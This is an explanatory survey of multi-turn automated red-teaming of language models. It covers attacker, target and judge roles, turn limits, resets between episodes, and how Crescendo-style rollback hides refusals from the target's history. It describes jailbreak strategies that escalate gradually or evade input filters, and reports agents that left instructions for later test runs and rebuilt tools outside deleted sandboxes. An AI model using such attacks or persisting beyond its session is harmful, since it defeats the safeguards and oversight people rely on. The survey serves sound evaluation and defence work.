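# Multi-turn episodes in automated red-teaming of language models: turn limits, end conditions and what carries over

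## What a red-teaming episode is, shown on the 2022 experiment

Red-teaming a language model means attacking it on purpose to find out where it misbehaves. It might produce an insult, a private phone number, or instructions for something dangerous. If it works as an agent with tools, the misbehaviour might be an action. People first did this by hand, writing provocative messages one at a time, which is slow and expensive. In automated red-teaming, a second language model writes the messages. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and much-cited example, an experiment at DeepMind. *Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) calls the automated form the standard approach.

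The *attacker* is the language model that writes the user's side of the conversation to find failures, and the *target* is the model or agent under test. The *goal* is the behaviour the attacker tries to elicit. A *judge*, which can be a trained classifier, another language model or a few lines of pattern-matching code, decides whether a reply or a whole conversation shows that behaviour. A *turn* is one attacker message and the target's reply. An *episode* is one conversation with one goal, from a fresh start to its end. The tester sets the rules for what counts as a fresh start and when an episode ends, and these rules can affect the reported failure rate.

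### Why some failures need a conversation

Some failures depend on earlier turns, so testers can't expose them with single questions, however many they ask. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that take images as well as text, contains two kinds of such cases. In the first, the user's intent becomes unsafe only after several turns, and models handle the harmless early questions correctly but fail to adjust as the conversation escalates. In the second, the model refuses at the start but helps later, when the same matter comes back in questions that look legitimate on their own.

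Models can be much less safe later in a conversation than in their first reply. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) covers three open-weight models and two harmful objectives. The share of safe replies was high on the first turn and fell as low as 15% in longer conversations. The study is small and is presented as a proof of concept. Model rankings are less affected. In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), scores on isolated requests and continuing conversations correlate at 0.732 (Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 would mean the same order in both). A buyer can therefore learn something from a single-turn test about how models compare in conversation, but some models change rank considerably. GLM-4-32B moved from sixth place on single requests to first in conversation, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite dropped from third to eighth.

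Part of the explanation is that a longer conversation contains more attempts. A target that fails on one reply in twenty, independently each time, has about one chance in three of failing at least once in eight replies. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) argues that the history itself also changes the odds. It attributes many failures to the way context builds up, and says models that look robust on isolated prompts can collapse quickly and reproducibly in a structured conversation. History can also help the target. In *There are Levels to It*, Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025) object to methods that make many attempts but hide the earlier ones from the target, because the target then lacks the context it would need to defend itself, and the attacker's success rate comes out too high.

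### The episode as a Markov decision process

Recent work on attackers describes all this in terms borrowed from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and receiving a numerical reward. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely, and the rule by which the program picks its next action is its *policy*. The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process, and its parts map onto a red-teaming episode quite directly:

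- The **state** is the goal plus the conversation so far. Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025), in *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, write the starting state as s₀ = (g, ∅), a goal and an empty history. After t turns it is s_t = {g, [(c₁, q₁, r₁), …, (c_t, q_t, r_t)]}, where q is the attacker's message, r the target's reply and c the attacker's private reasoning before the message. The target receives the messages and replies but never g or c.
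- The **action** is the attacker's next message.
- The **transition** is the target's reply, which extends the history and so produces the next state. Belaire and colleagues write its probability as a product: the chance of each token (a word or piece of a word) given everything before it, multiplied along the reply. Because the target samples its words, the same message sent from the same state can fail once and succeed the next time.
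- The **reward** is the judge's score. Jao and Lampinen give every turn a number between 0 and 1. Guo and colleagues give the whole conversation a 1 if the judge's harm score passes 0.5 on any turn, and otherwise a 0.
- The **turn limit** is the largest number of turns an episode may have (reinforcement learning calls it the horizon). An episode may also stop earlier because of something that happened in it, such as a success.

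With these parts in place one can say exactly what a harmless-looking opening message is worth. The value of a state, V(s), is the judge's score at that point plus the discounted score that the attacker can expect later:

V(s) = r(s) + γ · E[V(s′)]

Here r(s) is the current score, s′ is the state one turn later, and E is the average over the messages the attacker might send and the replies the target might give. The factor γ, which Jao and Lampinen set at 0.9, makes later rewards count for a little less. Suppose an episode scores 0 on its first three turns and 1 on the fourth, where it ends. The fourth turn then has value 1, the third 0.9, the second 0.81 and the first about 0.73. Scoring each turn separately would give the first three messages a value of 0.

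Belaire and colleagues give three reasons why multi-turn attackers are hard to train: the reward for a successful attack comes only at the end of a long conversation, an attack can take many turns, and there is practically no limit to the possible messages. They argue that earlier attackers trained by reinforcement learning optimised each message for its immediate effect and could not account for what it might make possible later.

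"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This is close to true for a plain chatbot when the state contains the whole conversation, since the chatbot computes its reply only from that conversation. The assumption is less reliable when the attacker works from less than the full record. In *Reject, Remember, Retry*, Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026) built an attacker that reads a short running summary instead of the transcript. They acknowledge that treating the summary as the state is an approximation, and that the target's underlying disposition to refuse is hidden from the attacker in any case.

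### The 2022 experiment: one question, one reply

Perez and colleagues started with single-turn episodes. Their target was Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, a version of DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher. A hand-written sample conversation, placed before the user's message, made it behave like a polite assistant. The attacker was also Gopher, with a different prompt. The judge was a smaller Gopher, with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD) dataset, a collection of conversations in which paid people tried to provoke chatbots. The judge assigned each utterance a probability of being offensive, and 0.5 or more counted as a failure.

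The attacker generated questions, the target replied to them, and the judge evaluated each question-reply pair. In the simplest version, called zero-shot because the attacker sees no examples, the attacker's prompt was only the beginning of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, with nothing hostile in it. Perez and colleagues sampled until they had half a million different questions, cutting each one off after its first question mark. The judge flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%).

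Perez and colleagues then tried three ways to make the questions harder. The first put five earlier questions into the attacker's prompt as examples, favouring those that had drawn offensive replies. The second fine-tuned the attacker on the questions that had worked. The third used reinforcement learning, with a reward that rose with the probability the judge assigned to the reply being offensive, and a fixed penalty for any output without a question mark. The training objective also included a KL penalty, which kept the attacker close to the original model by penalising differences in word choice. They trained three attackers with different weights on the KL penalty.

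| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 70.5% |
| Earlier questions as examples | 7.7% | 7.1% | 66.8% |
| Fine-tuning on successes | 8.7% | 9.0% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty weight 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty weight 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 33.3% |
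| Reinforcement learning, penalty weight 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 23.3% |
| People (BAD dataset) | 11.7% | 35.6% | 69.1% |

The attacker in the bottom reinforcement-learning row had a 42% success rate, but about 78% of its questions contain the word "invisible". Asking the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it worked well, so the attacker kept doing it. Belaire and colleagues call this narrowing, or mode collapse, a common failure of fine-tuning by reinforcement learning. The 42% success rate shows that one weakness is easy to reach, but gives little indication of how many weaknesses there are. The zero-shot run is more useful for that purpose, despite its 3.7% success rate. The attacker with the weakest incentive to drift (weight 0.4) is arguably the most useful of the three, since its questions were about as difficult and as varied as those of the paid human adversaries.

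The judge also makes mistakes. It was right 84.5% of the time on the BAD data, which is accurate enough for comparing methods but not for counting rare events. Because it errs on roughly one utterance in six and flags fewer than one reply in twenty-five, a large share of the flagged replies could be false alarms. Perez and colleagues advise more generally that testers using a flawed classifier should treat its hits as candidates for a second check.

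For other harms, they changed the judge and kept everything else the same. A search for runs of thirteen consecutive words that also occur in the training data found 1,709 replies with leaked text among the half million. Text patterns for phone numbers matched 3,206 of 100,000 replies to a fresh set of questions. They also asked the same questions about many groups of people and compared how often the replies were offensive. No judge, however good, can establish a difference between groups from a single reply.

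### The 2022 experiment: full dialogues

The dialogue experiment extends the same set-up over several turns. The attacker writes a message, the target replies, and both are added to the history that the attacker uses to write its next message. Perez and colleagues capped the exchange at 16 utterances, eight from each speaker. (They call this 16 turns, but it is eight if a turn is a message plus its reply.) A dialogue ended early if the attacker produced two newlines in a row, which they took as a sign that the conversation was over. This happened in 25% of dialogues.

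They compared four ways of writing the user's side:

- a plain instruction to the attacker to provoke the chatbot without being too rude itself;
- the same instruction, with a question from the single-turn tests as the opening message;
- two sample dialogues from BAD in the attacker's prompt, drawn from the 85 in which the chatbot had given seven or more offensive replies;
- a harmless control, in which the chatbot's own polite prompt produced both sides of the conversation.

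For each method, the researchers sampled 4,000 dialogues and ran the judge over the target's replies. None of these attackers were trained for the task, so the experiment involved no learning from a reward. A Markov decision process describes the experiment well, but that is a later interpretation.

With every adversarial method, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on. The next reply was also more likely to be offensive the more offensive replies had come just before it, from one up to seven in a row. Perez and colleagues concluded that some harmful behaviour appears only over several turns, and that offensive dialogues should stop as early as possible.

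The rise is not just the effect of more attempts, because it is measured as the share of offensive replies at each point in the conversation, which would stay flat if every reply carried the same independent risk. A bias in the judge is a more serious possible explanation. Perez and colleagues noticed that the judge flagged the attacker's questions 3.5 times as often as the chatbot's replies, and they traced this to its training data. The human provocateur always speaks first in BAD, so the judge had learned to flag odd-numbered utterances more often. Placing a "Hello" before each question, which moves it to an even position, cut the flagged share by a factor of 3.5. This bias cannot produce the rise, because the target always speaks in even positions. The judge might also have learned to flag later utterances more often, but that should have produced a rise in the harmless control too, since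 the same judge scored it, and Perez and colleagues claim the upward trend only for the adversarial methods.

The early endings make the curve slightly less reliable. If a quarter of the dialogues in each method stopped early, about 3,000 of the 4,000 reached the last turn. Those 3,000 are not a random sample, because they are the ones in which the attacker did not write a closing signal. If the attacker tended to end the tamer conversations, the late replies would look worse than they would have if every dialogue had continued. The bias could equally run the other way.

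The finding that offensive replies tend to follow earlier offensive replies is harder to interpret. An offensive reply in the history may push the target towards more of the same, which is plausible for a model that continues the text in front of it. Alternatively, some dialogues may have been bad throughout because they had a more provocative attacker or a worse opening. Both explanations fit the same conditional frequencies. Separating them would require an intervention, such as replacing an offensive reply with a harmless one and continuing the conversation from there. The practical advice to cut a bad dialogue short is stronger if the first explanation is right. Under the second, stopping early still spares the user the rest of the dialogue, but the early reply is only a sign that more offensive replies are likely.

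These percentages describe an early-2022 chatbot that relied on a prompt to keep it polite, and they are now only of historical interest. The arrangement of attacker, target and judge has lasted. In their summary, published with DeepMind on 7 February 2022, Perez and colleagues already listed "conversational harms" as a separate category and presented the method as one tool to use alongside many others.

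### What the design left open

Perez and colleagues wanted to know whether the method worked at all, and they could set the rules of an episode in a few lines. Resetting the target was the easiest part. Dialogue-Prompted Gopher drew only on its prompt and the current conversation, so clearing the conversation history reset it completely. Opening a new chat would not reset an agent that can write to a file or a database, because anything it wrote would still be there.

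Episodes had no standard length. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe a large human counterpart to the experiment at Anthropic, in which 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks. They asked the crowdworkers for four turns on a single topic but enforced no strict limit, and most conversations lasted one to four turns. If offensive replies become more frequent as a conversation continues, a limit of four turns and a limit of eight will give different failure rates for the same chatbot.

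Episodes also differ in when they stop. Perez and colleagues did not end a dialogue at its first offensive reply, so they could measure what came after it. Guo and colleagues end the episode as soon as the judge reports a success. This saves queries when the attacker needs only one success, but it leaves no later turns to study. The two-newline rule ends a dialogue based on the attacker's formatting, regardless of what the target did.

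In the dialogue experiment, the attacker saw the whole conversation so far but kept nothing for the next one. In the single-question tests, one method added successful questions to the attacker's prompt, and two others used them to change its weights. A tester could in principle do either with whole conversations, but the attacker would then be stronger in the thousandth episode than in the first, and an average over all episodes would not describe the attacker at either point.

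The effects of these choices are also hard to separate when people compare methods. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that multi-turn attacks usually come as complete packages, so a higher success rate may reflect better messages, a better rule for when to retry or change direction, or a larger search budget.

The last open choice is how to count successes. Perez and colleagues reported the share of replies that were offensive. Later papers mostly report an attack success rate, which is the share of goals for which the judge finds at least one success within the budget, meaning everything the attacker may use on one goal. The 2022 dialogues had only one general goal, to provoke offensive language, so this rate would not have been a useful measure. Ganguli and colleagues scored every reply in a conversation and kept the worst score, though using the mean instead made no significant difference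 to their results. They also asked people to rate how successful the attacks had been, and the raters often disagreed. On a five-point scale, their agreement was 0.32 by Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect. The highest agreement was 0.55, when the ratings were reduced to yes or no and the original tester's own rating was left out.

If the second reply in an eight-turn episode is offensive and the other seven are polite, the result depends on how the episode is scored. The target fails one time in eight when scored by share of replies, and fails outright when scored by its worst reply. A judge that reads only the final reply would pass it. In *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better*, Kasu, Lukas and Poppi (2026) warn particularly about judging by the final reply. They report that a reasoning model can settle on an unsafe stance early in a long dialogue and still have a final-turn refusal rate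 that looks the same as a well-behaved model's.

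## What to reset, and what each side may remember during an episode

Unlike Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, a current chatbot or agent can carry traces of an earlier episode in several places besides the conversation, and so can the attacker. A reset, the return of the target and its surroundings to their starting condition, has to cover all of them:

- The target's conversation. With some targets the tester's program sends the whole history along with every message, and a fresh start means sending an empty history. Other targets keep the history on their own servers under a session identifier. Palo Alto Networks' *Multi-turn Attack Support*, the documentation of a commercial red-teaming product, tells testers to configure how the program extracts that identifier from a reply and inserts it into the next request. A program that reuses an old identifier continues the old conversation, even if its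 own log starts from a blank page.
- The system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and the list of tools. An operator may edit either one in the middle of a long test campaign.
- Saved user memory, meaning the notes some assistants keep about a user from one chat to the next. Opening a new chat leaves these in place.
- Files, databases, running programs and outside accounts that the target can change through its tools.
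- The attacker's own context. An attacker that still has the last transcript in view starts with an advantage. *RedCodeAgent* (2025), an attacker for coding agents, stores its successes for later test cases on purpose, but it also has an independent mode.

An episode can start with state left over from earlier activity. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security benchmark for agents, has 104 tasks that begin with contaminated memory, in which a stored rule ties an ordinary-looking phrase to an unsafe action. The user's visible request is harmless. *SWE-Residual* (2026) starts coding agents in the state that another agent's attempt left behind, including live processes. For tests like these, a reset has to reproduce the leftover state exactly. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) offers more than 50 environments that testers can return to any chosen state, and notes that earlier red-teaming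 environments often lack flexible resets. Leftover state can also distort the results of a benchmark that assumes a clean start.

### How one episode contaminates the next

Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, built a small version of the problem by replaying fixed tool calls, with no language model, against a local service that could apply a write after a delay. Run A sent the service a request to write a value and then ended. Run B began with fresh task state and wrote its own starting value to the service. Run B counted as a success if that value was still there at scoring.

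When the two runs shared the service, A changed B's result in 150 of 200 pairs. This happened in every pair with a delay of 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. In the other 50 there was no delay, so A's write landed first and B's starting value replaced it. Giving each run its own storage key brought the count to 0 of 200. A verified reset also brought it to 0. The reset waited for A's operation to finish, then restored B's starting value and checked it before B began.

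As Casheekar and Tangirala say, the 75% results from the chosen delays and can't be used to estimate how often this happens in practice. Run B got a kind of fresh start, but it came too early, while A's work was still in progress. A tester can make the same mistake by wiping an agent's environment as soon as the last message arrives.

Casheekar and Tangirala cite two real cases. In one, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent left instructions and files that later test runs found and used. AISI had given its agents access to the open internet, to match what a capable human attacker would have. In the other, the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, an agent used public services and rebuilt its tools across short-lived sandboxes. Deleting a sandbox does not remove anything the agent has stored outside it.

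Contamination between runs can make attacks look more or less successful than they are. Leftover notes from a successful attack would make the next one easier, while an account that a provider has flagged for abuse might meet more refusals. In both cases the runs are no longer independent, and a margin of error that assumes they are will usually be too narrow. Casheekar and Tangirala recommend modelling the dependence between runs or counting linked runs as one unit, which turns the 400 runs in their experiment into 200 pairs.

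Thorough resets can be slow. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) describes a training system for agents that operate phones, where a complete reset takes several minutes. The system therefore only returns to the home screen after each episode, with an occasional hard reset, and changes to files or the clipboard may persist into the next episode. No local reset can undo a social media post. The paper treats these leftover changes as useful noise, which is reasonable for training an agent to cope with messy devices but much harder to defend when measuring a failure rate.

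Published protocols often don't fully specify what is reset between runs. Casheekar and Tangirala read the public documentation of ten agent benchmarks. It was explicit about what is reset or deliberately kept for eight of them, and partly explicit for the other two. None had a complete rule for operations still running at the end of a run. Two had a partial rule, six had none, and the issue didn't apply to the remaining two. Only three had explicit evidence for counting runs separately. The sample was hand-picked and assessed by a single reviewer, and some of the benchmarks may have undocumented safeguards.

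### Retry, rollback, restart and new episode

A reset marks the boundary between episodes. The tester can also let the attacker try again within an episode or between two attempts at the same goal. The several ways to do this differ in what each side can still see.

| Operation | What the target still has | What the attacker usually keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Retry a turn | The whole conversation, including its refusal | The whole conversation |
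| Rollback | The conversation up to an earlier turn | Everything, including the deleted turns |
| Restart the same goal | Nothing | Nothing, or notes on the failed attempt |
| New episode, new goal | Nothing | Nothing, unless the design carries experience over |

A restart is technically a new episode, but it still draws on the same goal's budget. If one of ten restarts succeeds, the result is one broken goal out of one, whereas one success across ten new goals is one out of ten.

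Papers use words such as "restart" and "retry" loosely. In *MT-JailBench*, a "restart" means rolling back to an earlier turn, possibly the first. *PsychoPass* (2026) describes an attacker that discards the last exchange and "retries" the same position, which is a rollback of one turn. To find out what an experiment did, a reader has to check what the program deleted and from which side's history.

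### Crescendo's backtracking

The best-known rollback belongs to Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, present as an attack that opens with a harmless question and approaches the goal in small steps, relying on the target's own earlier replies. Their automated version uses GPT-4 as both attacker and judge. It keeps two histories, one for the target and one for the attacker, and each round goes like this:

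1. The attacker writes a message, and the program adds it to both histories.
2. The target replies on the basis of its own history.
3. A separate judge checks whether the reply is a refusal or whether a content filter blocked it. If so, the program deletes the message from the target's history and starts the next round. The attacker's history keeps the message, marked as refused.
4. If the target did answer, the reply joins its history. The attacker's history receives a summary of the reply and the main judge's score.

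After a rollback, the attacker's history still shows which request failed, but the target's history no longer contains that request. The program runs this procedure ten times for each task, restarting each time with both histories empty.

Anyone who reads only the surviving transcript will think the target never objected, because the refusals have been deleted from it. PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red-teaming toolkit, keeps the refusals. In *Source code for pyrit.executor.attack.multi_turn.crescendo*, a rollback copies the target's conversation without its last turn, continues in the copy, and files the original as "pruned". The attacker's next prompt includes the text of the refused message.

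The two versions also count refused messages differently. In the 2024 pseudocode, a refused message uses up one of the ten rounds, so a run sends at most ten messages and the paper's separate limit of ten rollbacks has no effect. In PyRIT, a rollback does not count as a turn and has its own limit, ten by default, so a "ten-turn" attack can send twenty messages. If the attacker uses up its rollbacks, later refusals stay in the target's history. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports ten turns and ten rollbacks per trial, while *PsychoPass* allows eight turns and two rollbacks, for at most ten messages. Extra tries can raise the reported success rate, so a turn limit is hard to interpret without the rollback limit.

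Microsoft's PyRIT guide, *Crescendo Attack (Multi-Turn)*, says the attack backtracks the attacker's memory after a refusal, but the code backtracks the target's memory. If the refusals were removed from the attacker's memory, it could keep sending the same rejected message.

Real users can often roll back a conversation too. Russinovich and colleagues first ran Crescendo by hand, with at most four attempts per task. They used the edit button to change and resubmit a message when ChatGPT or Gemini refused it. Where a chat service had no such feature, they started over in a new session. Someone who reaches a model through a programming interface and sends the history with each request can delete or rewrite any part of that history. Partly for this reason, Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025) recommends that providers hold some of the conversation state on their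 own servers. A customer talking to a support bot that stores the history itself and offers no edit button can retry or restart, but not roll back, so testing that bot with rollback overstates what its users can do.

Deleting a turn from an agent's conversation does not undo what the agent did in that turn. If the agent wrote a file and the tester rolls back only the dialogue, the file remains, but the agent's history has no record of where it came from. A user who can edit earlier messages could create the same situation, so it may be worth testing, but it is a different test from one that also restores the files.

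Petri, an open-source auditing tool, gives its attacker the same one-sided memory, according to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*.

### An attacker trained on whole conversations

Rollback removes selected turns from the target's view, while some test designs show the target only the latest message. Belaire and colleagues measure the effect of this stricter limit in the 2026 revision of their paper, using seven existing attack methods and one attacker they trained themselves for long conversations.

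Their attacker has two levels, both built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The high-level policy reads the goal and the conversation so far and chooses an approach for the next message. One version picks from ten fixed templates, most of them personas, and another writes its own instruction of fewer than 25 tokens. The low-level policy then writes the message, token by token, from the conversation and the chosen approach. Only the high-level policy receives the goal directly.

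A value function covers the whole conversation. For a conversation s and an approach g, it estimates

Q(s, g) = E[R(reply) − R(message) + γ · V(s′)]

R is the probability that LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, assigns to the label "unsafe" for a text in its context. The other symbols mean the same as in the earlier value equation. Because γ is 0.99, a reward four turns away loses only about 4% of its value. The attacker therefore has good reason to use turns for preparation.

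The immediate reward is therefore the harm in the reply minus the harm in the attacker's own message. If a mild message scores 0.2 and draws a reply that scores 0.9, the reward is 0.7. If a blunt message scores 0.8 and draws the same reply, the reward is only 0.1, and if the target refuses with a reply that scores 0.05, the reward is −0.75. This pushes the attacker towards messages that an input filter would let through. When Belaire and colleagues dropped the subtraction, training did not make the attacks harder to detect.

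One score per message gives little information about which words helped, so the low-level policy gets a finer signal. The program masks a token, scores the exchange again, and credits the token with the difference. It does the same for pairs of tokens, chosen from the five that get the most attention in LlamaGuard, because two words can be harmful only in combination. An additional term rewards messages that resemble the chosen approach.

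Both levels matter. On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, the full system succeeded on 75.2% of goals within five turns, the low-level policy alone on 31.2%, and the same system without training on 2.1%.

A weakness of the reward is that it measures whether a reply is unsafe rather than whether it does what the goal describes, and the test counts an episode as a success as soon as a reply is toxic. The paper prints one dialogue in which the goal concerns self-harm but the target's last reply is about bullying. That reply is a failure of the target, but arguably not the failure the attacker was meant to elicit.

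### Last message only, or the whole history

Belaire and colleagues ran every method against the same targets under two conditions. The target received only the latest message in one condition and the whole dialogue in the other. The attacker saw the whole dialogue in both. The figures are the percentage of HarmBench goals on which an attack succeeded within five turns.

| Attack method | Llama-3.1-8B, last message only | Llama-3.1-8B, whole history | GPT-5.4-mini, last message only | GPT-5.4-mini, whole history |
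|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belaire and colleagues | 75.2 | 62.5 | 35.0 | 41.0 |
| WildTeaming | 65.0 | 10.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| X-Teaming | 50.5 | 41.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| APRT | 42.0 | 14.2 | 14.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 38.75 | 22.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MTSA | 33.3 | 28.37 | 31.5 | 8.0 |
| Ferret | 31.25 | 23.8 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| HARM | 10.2 | 17.5 | 24.7 | 20.0 |

A target that receives only the latest message is in effect restarted after every turn, while the attacker keeps a record of all its attempts. This is like a user opening a new chat for each message, which many people could do. The left-hand figure for each model is a valid measure of five linked single-message attempts, but presenting it as the result of a five-turn conversation is misleading.

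The change hurts WildTeaming most. It builds messages by combining known jailbreak tactics, and a target that can see several such messages in a row may recognise the pattern more easily. The adaptation may also be partly responsible. Belaire and colleagues fitted methods that make no use of history into a conversation by joining all the turns into one prompt, and a method can do badly in a format it wasn't designed for. The table can't distinguish between these explanations.

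Letting the target see the conversation history does not always help the defence. With the full history visible, the paper's own method rose from 35.0% to 41.0% against GPT-5.4-mini, and HARM rose from 10.2% to 17.5% against Llama. The paper's successful attacks on GPT-5.4-mini also took longer, averaging 4.68 turns instead of 2.52, which fits the idea that the attacker was using earlier turns to prepare later ones. The six-point rise is not conclusive. The table has no error bars, and if each figure rests on 500 test conversations (the paper describes five sets of 100), the difference has a standard error of about three points. WildTeaming's 55-point fall is much too large to be explained by an error of that size.

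A second experiment allowed 30 turns and always showed the target the whole history. These are the success rates on HarmBench's validation set:

| Attack method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belaire and colleagues, written approaches | 95.0 | 86.5 | 55.0 |
| Belaire and colleagues, templates | 96.0 | 89.1 | 43.5 |
| X-Teaming | 86.1 | 22.1 | 17.5 |
| Ferret | 82.5 | 81.7 | 18.7 |
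| MTSA | 77.0 | 35.0 | 31.5 |
| WildTeaming | 76.1 | 45.7 | 15.0 |
| PAIR | 52.5 | 33.3 | 12.5 |
| APRT | 45.0 | 47.2 | 35.3 |
| HARM | 22.0 | 21.5 | 6.3 |

On two other collections, WildBench and JailbreakBench, the version with written approaches scored between 66.0% and 78.0% against the two Llama models. It had the highest score in almost every comparison, though WildTeaming beat it on WildBench against the smaller model (77.5% to 76.0%).

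The 25 extra turns probably explain some of WildTeaming's rise from 10.3% to 76.1% between the two tables, but the models and test sets also differ. Only Llama-3.1-8B appears in both tables, the 30-turn test used HarmBench's validation set along with the two other collections, and the closed model changed from GPT-5.4-mini to the older GPT-4o. An appendix table of the same 30-turn experiment also differs from the main one in several cells. It lists MTSA at 87.0% instead of 77.0% against the smaller Llama, and X-Teaming at 12.1% instead of 22.1% against the larger one, so gaps of a few points between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

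### Checking that a reset worked

A reset command that returns without an error shows only that the command ran. The checks below draw on Casheekar and Tangirala's advice for agent evaluations, with additions for red-teaming.

1. Write down the starting condition before the first episode: model version, system prompt, tools, memory entries, files and accounts. Store a fingerprint of each item that a program can compare automatically.
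2. Before each reset, wait for unfinished operations to end, or cancel them and get confirmation. Casheekar and Tangirala propose an "open-effects record" for this. It has an entry for every action that might outlast the run, with an identifier that lets the tester look up what became of it.
3. After the reset, compare the actual state with the record. Read the saved memory directly, since asking the target what it remembers is not a reliable check.
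4. Confirm that target and attacker both have new session identifiers, and that the attacker's context holds only the goal and whatever the design allows it to keep.
5. In a trial run, plant a different nonsense word in the conversation, the user memory and a file. Reset, then search for all of them. A word that survives also identifies the place that the reset missed.
6. Run a canary conversation, which is a fixed, harmless dialogue whose only purpose is to reveal changes in the target. Repeat it many times before the campaign to learn how much the replies vary by chance, then repeat it after resets throughout the campaign, and clean up after the canary too. Compare rates, such as how often the target declines a borderline but harmless request, because the wording will differ anyway. Twenty repeats would still miss a fault that shows up in one conversation out of ten about 12% of the time.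 A canary can also miss a stored rule that waits for a particular phrase, like those in *AgentCanary*, so it can't replace the direct inspection in step 3.
7. Run some pairs of episodes in reverse order, and some after an episode in which the attacker did nothing. In the delayed-write experiment, the contamination of B disappeared when B ran before A and when A wrote nothing. If a result depends on what ran before it, something is leaking.
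8. List whatever the reset could not restore, such as public posts or a provider's record of the account, and count the episodes that share it as one linked group.

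## Setting the turn limit

After the target is reset, the attacker could in principle keep talking to it indefinitely, so testers set a turn limit. They do this partly to control cost, since a few goals the attacker never achieves could otherwise use up most of the budget. A shared limit also makes results easier to compare, because an attacker with thirty turns has more chances than one with five. For attackers trained by reinforcement learning, episode length also affects training. If the only reward comes at the end, a longer episode provides less information about which messages helped, because the same reward covers more of them.

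### What the extra turns cost

Most of the cost of a long conversation comes from rereading it. Suppose the program sends the whole history with every message and each turn adds L tokens. The target then processes L tokens on the first turn, 2L on the second, and so on. Over n turns this adds up to

L · n(n + 1) / 2

If each turn adds 500 tokens and the target model processes the whole conversation every turn, it processes 7,500 tokens over five turns, 27,500 over ten and 232,500 over thirty. Going from five turns to thirty therefore multiplies the token count by 31. The attacker also has to process the conversation again each turn, as does any judge that checks the full conversation after every turn.

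These figures ignore prompt caching, in which a provider stores the part of a conversation it has already processed and charges less to reuse it. If rereading were free, only new tokens would add to the cost: 2,500 for five turns and 15,000 for thirty. Depending on the discount, a thirty-turn episode costs between 6 and 31 times as much as a five-turn one.

When episodes end at the first success, those against a weak target usually stop well before the limit. Raising the limit therefore adds far fewer turns against a weak target than against a strong one.

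### Turns, actions, tokens or time

The turn is a natural unit for a chatbot because each message gets one reply, but a single message to an agent can start hours of work. *ANCHOR* (2026), a framework for testing agents that operate a computer through its command line, describes agents that take hundreds of actions in a session lasting several hours. Tasks in the earlier benchmark OS-Harm fit into about 15 steps.

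*ANCHOR* draws its test tasks from US court records of real crimes. Its attacker breaks a goal into a to-do list, gives the agent one item per turn, and reads the resulting files before moving on. If the agent refuses partway through, the program restores the files' last saved version and the attacker tries the item another way. The history can reach hundreds of thousands of tokens, so the program summarises it piece by piece until it fits within 10,000.

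On 30 tasks, this attacker averaged 3.9 to 4.7 turns against five open-weight models, and no conversation went past nine. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, it averaged 19.7 turns, with a maximum of 38. Haiku had refused every task when asked directly, and 81% of tasks when the trained attacker had only one message. In the multi-turn conversations, the refusal rate was zero for Haiku and all the other targets.

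A ten-turn limit would have changed nothing for the five open-weight models. For Haiku, the mean and maximum number of turns imply that it would have cut off at least 11 of the 30 conversations. Haiku would probably then have looked much safer than the other models, even though the main difference was how many turns the attacks took to succeed.

A turn limit can also distort comparisons between versions of an attacker. In a ten-task test against Haiku, the full attacker completed every task in an average of 8.3 turns. Without the component that rewords refused requests, it still completed all ten but averaged 15.8 turns. Without its set of alternative approaches, it completed only two. A ten-turn limit could have made the rewording component look essential, although it mainly reduces the number of turns needed. Ten tasks are too few to base a limit on, since the full attacker averaged 19.7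 turns on the 30 tasks.

A tester can limit actions instead of turns, such as by stopping an agent after a fixed number of tool calls. This controls the amount of work more directly, but one agent may change ten files with a single command while another uses ten commands. For agents, it makes sense to limit both the number of turns and the actions within each turn, and to report both limits.

Token limits control cost most closely. Guo and colleagues cap the attacker's output at 256 tokens per turn and the target's reply at 150. They raise the target's limit to 1,200 for reasoning models, which use tokens to reason before they answer. A short reply limit can also affect the result. A reply of 150 tokens is about a paragraph, so a target that would otherwise give a long harmful answer in one turn may need several.

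A time limit is the hardest kind to reproduce, because how far an episode gets in a given time depends on hardware and server load. It is still useful as an emergency stop, or when the product under test limits session length.

### Limits in published systems

Published limits range from 5 turns to 30. The highest is Petri's current default of 30 (Meridian Labs, *Inspect Petri*), up from 15 in an earlier version (Safety Research, *Solver*). A study that used the default therefore has to state the version. *AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) divides the turns among five phases.

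| System | Turn limit | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues (DialTree) | 5 | One message and one reply per turn |
| Belaire and colleagues | 5 or 30 | Depends on the experiment |
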